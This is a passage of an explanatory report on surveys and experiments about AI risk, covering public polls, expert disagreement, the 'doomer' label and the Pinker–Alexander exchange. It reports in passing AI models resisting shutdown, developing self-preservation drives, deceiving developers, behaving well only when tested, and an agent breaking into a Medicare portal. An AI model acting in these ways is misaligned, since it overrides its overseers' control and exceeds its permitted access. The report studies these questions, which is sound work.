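Most of these experiments exposed people to a single set of messages. In real life, people hear about AI for years from friends, politicians and advertisers, many of whom contradict one another. The effect of one article may fade within days, or it may grow as similar warnings accumulate. Repeated warnings could also become less effective if nothing bad happens. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities with an hour-long test.

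People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their actions, as a much larger study of climate messages shows. In 2024 the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of eleven messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The best of them raised belief in climate change by 2.3% and support for climate policy by 2.6%. A gloomy message about the consequences of warming increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other.

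The researchers also gave people a tedious task and promised to pay for real trees to be planted if they completed enough of it. None of the eleven messages and exercises made people do more of this work, and several made them do less. The gloomy message was one of these, even though it had made people more likely to share information. This is uncomfortably close to the pattern for AI, where fear raises concern and support for a pause, but the prospect of extinction only weakly motivates people to act.

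Social Change Lab's petition is better evidence about action than any stated intention, because people actually signed it. But signing a petition during a survey takes only a few seconds. None of these experiments on AI measured whether people did anything that requires much more of them, such as going to a meeting or changing their vote.

Several of the researchers also had a stake in the results. Soares runs an organisation that wants to halt superintelligence. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise people through everyday concerns, the strategy its own test supported. Nadel promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations on their messages. Johanna's funding came from Lightspeed Grants, which has ties to the AI safety community.

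People who fear extinction presumably wanted messages about extinction to work, so the poor results for those messages are more believable than a success would have been. But most of these groups want the public to take AI risks more seriously and have little reason to study how to reassure people, which may help explain why there are so many tests of alarm and so few of dismissal. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that fear of catastrophe doesn't reduce worry about present harms deserves the most confidence, because they are political scientists who were testing a claim made by critics of alarm, and their experiments were much larger than the others on AI.

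## Surveys of the public and of AI experts

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought it was about right.

Other recent polls had similar results. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said in an Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 UK adults, reports that in December 2025, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and only 2% thought it was developing too slowly.

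People can dislike the pace of AI without fearing a catastrophe. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives more detail on the Associated Press poll. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. A truck driver in Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

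Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to call the pace too fast. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, polled 2,444 Americans about pausing some AI research and found that support did not differ by party. The questions differ too much to prove that the subject has become more partisan, but such a shift would be unsurprising, since President Trump now opposes a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

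In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, a report for the polling company Gallup, Diego-Rosell (2026) finds that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in the West. Campaigners for an international slowdown therefore can't assume that voters in other countries are as worried about AI as Americans and Britons are.

### From "too fast" to a pause or a ban

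People can say that AI is moving too fast without supporting any action to slow it. Some polls instead ask them to choose between a cautious approach and a fast one, and large majorities usually choose caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors from the start, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted quick development even if it led to mistakes. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

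These questions probably make caution look more popular than it is. Hardly anyone favours making mistakes, and neither question had an answer for people who are content with the present speed. When the Associated Press and NORC offered "about right" as an answer, a quarter of respondents chose it.

A pause is a more definite request, and it also polls well. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third supported both stopping now and continuing slowly. Many people seem to endorse whatever form of caution the pollster offers. The institute campaigns for a pause, which is another reason to want the result confirmed by a different organization's poll.

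Rethink Priorities deliberately made the question in its 2023 poll more neutral than YouGov's. YouGov had found 58–61% support for a pause and 19–23% opposition, depending on the wording. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% support and 25% opposition. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, but several points of YouGov's majority may have come from the wording.

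The gap of more than ten points between that 51% and the Future of Life Institute's figure doesn't show that support for a pause has grown, because the questions were different. "Until safety is proven" sounds more reasonable than a pause with no stated purpose, and the 2023 question concerned only certain kinds of AI research.

Polls on a ban are mixed. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six weeks earlier, found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. These findings can both be true, because a person may want better chatbots and medical software but not want anyone to build a superintelligence, which is roughly what the October 2025 statement asked for. Voters may also oppose building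 superintelligence without wanting a law against it, and some may object more to companies being in charge than to the technology.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

The share of people who expect AI to cause human extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, YouGov asked how likely it was without giving a date, and 44% of Americans answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". When Rethink Priorities gave time frames, 22% thought it at least moderately likely in the next 50 years and 9% in the next ten. The answer scales also differed, but people answering a question with no date can count a disaster that might be centuries away.

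How a survey describes AI can affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities put the share at 48% a few months later. It also offered more finely graded answer options, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

These figures come from the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the public has become more worried since. By September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News. But that worry could include harm on any scale, such as a rogue program emptying a bank account.

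Recent articles can also report old data. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), published in March 2026, describes a June 2023 survey of 402 people recruited online. The researchers asked one of their two groups to chat with a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. The survey is poor evidence about what Americans feared in 2026.

The British survey helps explain how people can fear a catastrophe without expecting one. Respondents were very concerned about AI's role in biological weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, but they thought these dangers less likely than a loss of privacy or the replacement of low-paid jobs, which they feared and expected.

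### Agreement without urgency

Few people name AI as an extinction threat when nobody has mentioned it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It estimates that 9% of the British public would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and similar weapons at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%.

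When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them pick up to three, about 17% chose AI. The true effect of listing AI may be larger than that difference, because most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only two causes, while nearly everyone in the other survey filled all three spaces and so had more chances to mention AI.

In the 2023 poll of Americans, 4% chose AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war. About 72% said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, though 51% favoured a pause.

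AI also competes with more ordinary problems for voters' attention. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the 2026 midterm elections. In July, most voters wanted to hear candidates talk about economic issues, especially prices, according to a Pew survey reported in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026).

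Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of the respondents, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI and data centres. The staffers may have misjudged voters, but a legislator whose advisers don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters has little reason to spend time on it, however many people support a pause in surveys.

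### Is the gap complacency?

Some of the public probably accept that AI is dangerous but do little about it. But most people who supported a pause in 2023 can't have been complacent about extinction, because they didn't expect it. If 51% supported a pause and only 22% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years, then at least 29%, more than half of the supporters, wanted a pause without thinking extinction was that likely.

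Many of them may have had other reasons for wanting AI to slow down, such as concern about their jobs or their children's schooling. A voter who worries about AI taking jobs may tell a pollster that the most important issue is the economy. According to *UK Compass*, people encounter AI mainly through tools such as pricing algorithms and hiring software, often without calling it AI. A list of voters' priorities would then understate how much AI matters to them, although it would still be right in showing that extinction is not what worries them.

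Others may have had no opinion until the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that the subject was new to most respondents and that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot. In another of its surveys, Americans gave a median probability of about 15% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who had thought it through and believed in a 15% chance of everyone dying would presumably worry more than most Americans seemed to. As in the experiments on persuasion, people may produce a number because the question requires one.

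Some people are worried but see nothing useful they can do. In Britain, 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrust the government's ability to control it. In the United States, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trust either one. The Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This resembles the low efficacy that Witte thought would lead people to avoid a frightening subject, and others could easily mistake it for indifference.

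Rethink Priorities suggests another possible explanation, which is that some people think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly. This would be less of a problem when the pollster has put AI on the list. Its American poll contains a weak hint of this. Only 9% of respondents thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, but their average guess for the share of Americans who thought so was 18%. Respondents may have been attributing to others a belief they didn't want to admit to, or they may have overestimated how worried other people were.

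People can hold a firm view and still expect others to act on it. Nearly everyone wants aircraft inspected, but hardly anyone names aviation safety as a top concern, because they assume an agency is dealing with it. Most people don't assume that about AI. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

The evidence for weakly held opinions and for powerlessness is stronger than the evidence for complacency. In Britain, people who favour regulating AI are more politically active and more likely to vote than those who don't, which counts against the idea that concern about AI is idle talk. Pollsters could better distinguish these explanations by asking supporters of a pause what they would give up for it and whether they believe any politician could deliver one.

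### Whether opinions last and whether they change votes

Recent results from repeated polls mostly suggest growing unease about AI. The share of Americans who think the government is doing too little on AI rose from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Britain, a separate series of surveys found that support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% by 2024/25.

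Gallup (2026) reports that American attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. Nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 believe this, according to Semafor. Opinion could shift again, perhaps after a medical breakthrough or a serious accident.

Totals could also stay stable while many people change their minds, since as many might become worried as stop worrying. Researchers need to interview the same people more than once to find out how many keep their opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this with 1,241 Americans, interviewing them in early 2026 and again that summer.

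Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. This may be the most important change to track, because anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial of campaign messages.

It is much less clear that any of this changes votes. *UK Compass* makes the strongest claim, that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". People who had left the governing Labour Party since 2024 were more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Defectors who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who didn't tended to move to Reform UK, a party of the populist right. But people who are unhappy with the government, short of money or generally distrustful might well dislike both Labour and AI. The survey can't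 show that anyone switched because of AI, and *UK Compass* acknowledges that AI isn't the only cause.

An issue that ranks low nationally can still matter in particular places. Data centres were prominent in some major American races in 2026. A voter angry about a data centre may help elect someone who wants to restrict AI, but might be satisfied if the company built it in another state.

### Why AI experts disagree

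People who study AI are divided too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning to find out why. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part, in which case the results overstate how worried experts are.

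Participants rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
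|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
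| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that the risks are exaggerated. They would also like AGI sooner. The other group sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself, and they want more caution.

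The two clusters overlap. At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated, a belief in the "tool" cluster, and that researchers should be concerned about them, a belief in the "agent" cluster. These beliefs are compatible, since an engineer might find talk of 50% odds absurd and still think a 1% chance deserves attention.

Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to think that advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but they were much more confident that people could turn it off anyway. The two groups may therefore disagree more about how capable such a system would be than about what it would try to do.

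Field's most discussed finding links experts' knowledge of AI safety to their views on AI's risks. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap was wider between experts who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and those who didn't. Only 15% of those who knew it well thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

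Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. If so, teaching experts about that literature should make them more concerned. But causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who think the subject is science fiction.

The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms far better than the other experts and were far more worried, so they could produce much of a correlation this weak even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of them expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, including some who had presumably never heard of instrumental convergence.

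Field tested whether reading changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the view that knowledge raises concern, because participants read for only five minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, roughly 22 for each text.

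Sceptics could also use the argument from ignorance against the safety researchers, who were somewhat less familiar with advanced concepts in ordinary machine learning. A critic might say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Neither side can win the argument by showing that the other doesn't know certain technical terms.

According to Field, the largest survey of AI researchers is the one by AI Impacts. In its 2023 round, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophic outcomes was 5%, but roughly 40% of respondents put it above 10%. Those answers are now three years old and predate the models that write most of Anthropic's code. Field warns that even a few years can make such results invalid, since the release of ChatGPT alone noticeably changed how researchers saw AI progress.

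A newer survey would show what experts believe now, but not whether they are right. Building AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect the world, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Researchers could ask both clusters for predictions that can be checked within a year, such as whether a leading model will resist shutdown in a realistic test, and then compare their accuracy.

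## How labels such as doomer work in the debate

Field's survey showed that some AI experts think catastrophic risks are overstated but still want researchers to be concerned about them. In everyday argument, people often ignore such distinctions and call anyone who worries about AI catastrophe a "doomer".

### Three views under one word

"Doomer" has no agreed meaning, and people apply it to at least three different views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), for example, uses it for people concerned about existential risk from AI, which would include a large share of the researchers who build AI. Others reserve it for people whose p(doom) is above about 80%.

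| View | Someone who holds roughly this view | What a critic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is plausible enough to act on | Amodei, at 10–25% | The chance is negligible, or nothing worth its cost would reduce it |
| Catastrophe is probable | Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Things are more likely to go well than badly |
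| Catastrophe is nearly certain | Yampolskiy, at 99.9% | There is a realistic chance of things going well |

Near-certainty of catastrophe is by far the easiest of these positions to argue against, because a critic needs only one believable way for things to turn out well. But refuting Yampolskiy's near-certainty does not refute Amodei's lower estimate of the risk.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and therefore wants outside experts to test the most capable models. An opponent answers that the doomers are wrong, because nobody can know that AI will kill everyone. That is true, and it is a reasonable answer to Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. But the legislator never claimed to know this, and wants testing because the outcome is uncertain, which the opponent concedes. People can easily miss that the opponent has answered the wrong claim,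 because both the legislator and Yampolskiy are called doomers.

### Amodei's warning and Greenblatt's objection

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes it as a warning about AI's imminent risks, but the essay also asks readers to "avoid doomerism". Amodei uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He worries about the risks himself and adds that many people have thought about them soberly for years, so he is not criticizing everyone who worries.

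Few people in the policy debate believe that doom is inevitable. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic, campaign for a ban because they think people can still choose not to build a superintelligence. A belief in doom could be self-fulfilling if it made people give up, but that criticism hardly applies to people who are campaigning to prevent it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the core of Amodei's essay but objected to this part of it. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40%, because he thinks AI may soon automate AI research and quickly produce systems vastly more capable than people, and he doubts that current methods would control them. Someone could dispute either step, but calling the view quasi-religious would not show which step is wrong.

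Greenblatt accepts that some people with high estimates are sensationalist and unreasonable, but he objects to treating their faults as evidence against the estimate. Amodei presumably wouldn't want people to judge his own, lower estimate by the most sensationalist people who share it. Greenblatt also points out that some of Anthropic's alignment researchers think the risk is much higher than Amodei does, and wishes Amodei had answered their arguments instead of simplified ones.

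Greenblatt is right that a high estimate can be reasonable, though Amodei's definition of "doomer" is consistent with that. Many readers already use the word for anyone with a high p(doom), and a definition in one long essay won't stop them. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* shows how easily the meaning shifts. It describes Amodei as seeking a middle path between "quasi-religious" doomsday prophets and reckless "accelerationists", which turns his warning about a way of thinking into a description of a group of people.

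Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is harsher. He accuses Amodei of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" to look like a sensible person in the middle. A warning against quasi-religious thinking can discourage plain speaking, even though the two are different. It is unknown whether that happened here.

### Identity, silence and motives

A label can also turn a belief into an identity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% can lower it to 20% next month without much embarrassment, but someone who identifies as a doomer has to give up that identity to change their mind. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described signs of this after the pause letter, in a budding "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about future risks from powerful AI.

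Individual writers sometimes describe their own beliefs this way too. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* follows a "coming-out post" in which the blogger announced no longer being an AI doomer, and to which hundreds of people responded. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes the opposite change, from excitement about AI to extreme concern, and Borretti adopts the word himself. Both cases are some evidence against the fear that labels trap people, since both writers changed their minds in public and explained why. The Deep Dish blogger also revised part of the new argument after reading the criticism. But people who write essays about changing their minds are probably more able to do so than most.

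The social penalty for speaking is harder to observe. A junior official who thinks a 5% risk deserves preparation may keep quiet if colleagues would take speaking up as a sign of having joined a cult. If enough moderately worried people keep quiet, the public will hear mainly from those who don't care how they sound, some of whom have extreme views. The stereotype would then look more accurate than it is. The Rethink Priorities surveys contain only a weak hint of such embarrassment. Many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter, so the stigma cannot be overwhelming.

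Finally, people can use a label to question their opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes the extinction story to the AI industry. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to such charges partly by pointing out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

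A speaker's motive matters when they ask others to trust their judgment. If a chief executive gives a p(doom) without explaining it, listeners are entitled to ask who gains from the claim. The motive matters much less when the speaker gives reasons that others can check. Alexander's reply shows at most that the leaders are sincere, and sincere people are often wrong.

### The case for labels

People need short names for positions, and "person who thinks AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify urgent action" is too long for a headline. People who worry about AI also supplied some of the vocabulary when they started asking one another for their p(doom), so it is not surprising that they came to be called doomers.

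More descriptive names are available, such as "AI pessimist". The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes of the "superintelligence perspective", and defines it by three claims:

1. AI will automate most AI research within a few years, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task.
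3. Such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Williams points out that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, so a reader can agree about the direction and doubt the speed. That is hard to do with "doomer", which doesn't specify any claims. Williams also says it would be wrong to dismiss people who hold the perspective as charlatans. He calls them crazy in his title, but this does little damage because a careful account of their views follows.

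Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) also applies a label to an argument but still answers it. The talk describes a book by Bostrom as a synthesis of "the alarmist view" of AI, then sets out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs. It does so because enough people take the scenario seriously that the speaker felt obliged to do the same.

A stronger defence of "doomer" is that some alarm about AI resembles religious belief. A fairly small community with its own vocabulary expects an immensely powerful being to arrive soon and bring either paradise or the end of the world. Korman (2026) complains in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes ordinary security worse. Korman's example is an OpenAI agent that broke into a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

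Steven Pinker made a related criticism in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious assumption after another. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a chain has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, all five have only a 33% chance of being right, so it would be a mistake to feel certain of the conclusion. But 33% is still a very high chance of catastrophe, and several separate chains may lead to one.

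One way to tell a creed from a forecast is to ask what would change the person's mind. Someone who treats every missed date as a delay and every well-behaved model as deceptive has ruled out any evidence against their view. This test is not entirely fair to the worried side, because a dangerous model might behave well when it detects a test. Still, a forecaster should be able to name a result that would reassure them.

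Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post by Alexander, does fairly well on this test. Its estimates may be badly wrong, but people don't usually state a creed as probabilities, with reasons on both sides. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, and sets out reasons to go higher or lower. One reason for optimism is that language models have turned out surprisingly friendly. He considers himself more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety.

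When a belief does function as a creed, that is a reason to give less weight to the believers' confidence and to look harder at their arguments, but it doesn't make the belief false.

### Denier, accelerationist and shill

People who worry about AI also label their opponents. One such label is "denier", a word familiar from the climate debate, where it suggests that someone rejects overwhelming evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, so people who use the word in the AI debate assume what they need to prove.

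"Denier", like "doomer", covers several different views. LeCun thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, Brooks expects people to have time to react, and Kapoor and colleagues expect society to absorb AI more slowly than its capabilities improve. Evidence that models sometimes deceive their developers is a problem for anyone who thinks AI can't misbehave, but much less so for Kapoor and colleagues, who already want strong defences against AI's harms.

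"Accelerationist" is fairer, because it describes a policy preference and some people choose it for themselves. But it is a poor guide to what they want. Rao's case for pacing the frontier is explicitly accelerationist, so not every accelerationist opposes a slowdown.

"Shill" is the worst of these words. It accuses someone of supporting a position because of money, a factual claim that needs evidence. People could aim it equally at investors who oppose regulation or at researchers whose grants come from donors worried about AI. In either case, it is sensible to state the financial interest, allow for it when judging the person's testimony, and then respond to what they said.

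### What opponents actually disagree about

Sorting the two sides into camps might be reasonable if their values were incompatible. Koçak and colleagues tested whether they were by analyzing every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists', including those of people who had never met, to find where they disagreed.

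They classified each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgment or a definition. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers settled a more basic one. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments about existential risk with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

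| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or how things work. The labels "doomer" and "denier" don't show what these disagreements are about. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a bad one. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

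The disagreements are real, though, and LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree if they were more polite. In 82% of the comparisons between an optimist and a pessimist on existential risk, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For arguments about whether AI companions are good for human relationships, the figure was 26%.

Pessimists on all topics gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. That could mean that they argued more fully or, as Pinker might say, that their arguments had more premises that could be false.

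These results describe the guests of one podcast, chosen by one host, and long interviews give people more room than usual to explain themselves. People leave many of their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in the gaps, which may have hidden some conflicts or created others. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. An earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, which makes the finding more believable.

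Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements could turn into conflicts of identity and value, which would be much harder to resolve with evidence. Their study doesn't show that this is happening.

### How hostile the argument gets online

Podcast guests are mostly polite. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a much rougher setting, 25 Reddit forums between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one existed to support, oppose or argue about AI, and the other four were large general forums about AI. A language model classified about 336,000 posts as toxic or non-toxic, where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

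In the partisan forums 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in forums that supported AI and 29.1% in those that opposed it. The gap doesn't show that AI's supporters are ruder, because rates varied so much between forums that it could easily be chance (p = 0.70), and a single forum devoted to defending AI art supplied 94% of the posts on the supporting side.

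In forums that took a side on AI, toxic posts often attacked people on the other side, using names such as "AI bros" for those who promote the technology. In forums that supported AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who opposed it, and in forums that opposed AI, 46.5% attacked people who supported it. In the general forums, 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies.

Zhang and colleagues studied quarrels over generative AI in general, so their results don't measure the argument about catastrophe. Many of the forums are about art, and the one named after AI's dangers supplied less than 4% of the posts on the opponents' side. The study also didn't count uses of "doomer" or test whether insults cause hostility, and people who enjoy a fight may choose forums where they can find one.

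The toxicity rate in the partisan forums rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then stayed roughly level. In March 2025, when a new image generator caused an uproar, the number of posts more than doubled but the share that were toxic hardly changed. That suggests habitual hostility more than a steady increase. When people checked a sample by hand, they found that about 27% of the posts the model had labelled toxic were not.

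### Does a label change what people believe?

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of the word "doomer". Researchers could easily do so by showing two groups the same argument, attributed to "AI doomers" for one group and to "researchers worried about AI" for the other, and asking both how convincing it was and whether they would be willing to repeat it to colleagues.

The nearest evidence is about the label "conspiracy theory", and it is mildly reassuring. In two experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Michael Wood found that calling a claim a conspiracy theory, rather than describing it more neutrally, made no measurable difference to how much people believed it. In 2022 Karen Douglas and colleagues also found that the label didn't reduce belief, though people were more likely to apply it to claims they already disbelieved.

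The social penalty may be more serious. In 2018 Anthony Lantian and colleagues had some people write in favour of a conspiracy theory and others write against one. Those who wrote in favour expected others to think worse of them and were more afraid of exclusion. The study shows the stigma of a belief rather than of a word for it, but that sort of pressure could keep a worried official quiet.

These studies are not directly about AI. "Conspiracy theory" describes a claim, whereas "doomer" describes a person. Most people also already know what they think of conspiracy theories, but many have no settled view on AI catastrophe, so a label might influence them more. If "doomer" does work similarly, it would affect who speaks more than what listeners believe.

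### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent argument between a sceptic and a worrier in late 2026 began with Alexander's complaint about how Pinker characterised people who fear AI. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and accused him of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

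Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying that such events reward clever insults and reduce a complex subject to two sides. He apologised for any unintended offence, and said that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

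Pinker is right to distinguish between ideas and people, but he hasn't always done so. In the 2023 passage he wrote that the AI-risk community shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of rationalism and effective altruism. It is fair to criticize the habit, which is the long chain of assumptions, but the overlapping membership is irrelevant to whether those assumptions are true. The paperclip story is also an easy target, since people can reject it and still worry about automated AI research.

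Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and was no gentler. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. But he promised to answer Pinker's four arguments in order, and began with the one about intelligence.

Pinker argued that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

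Alexander answered that he needs only a much simpler claim: each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and noted that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and making forecasts.

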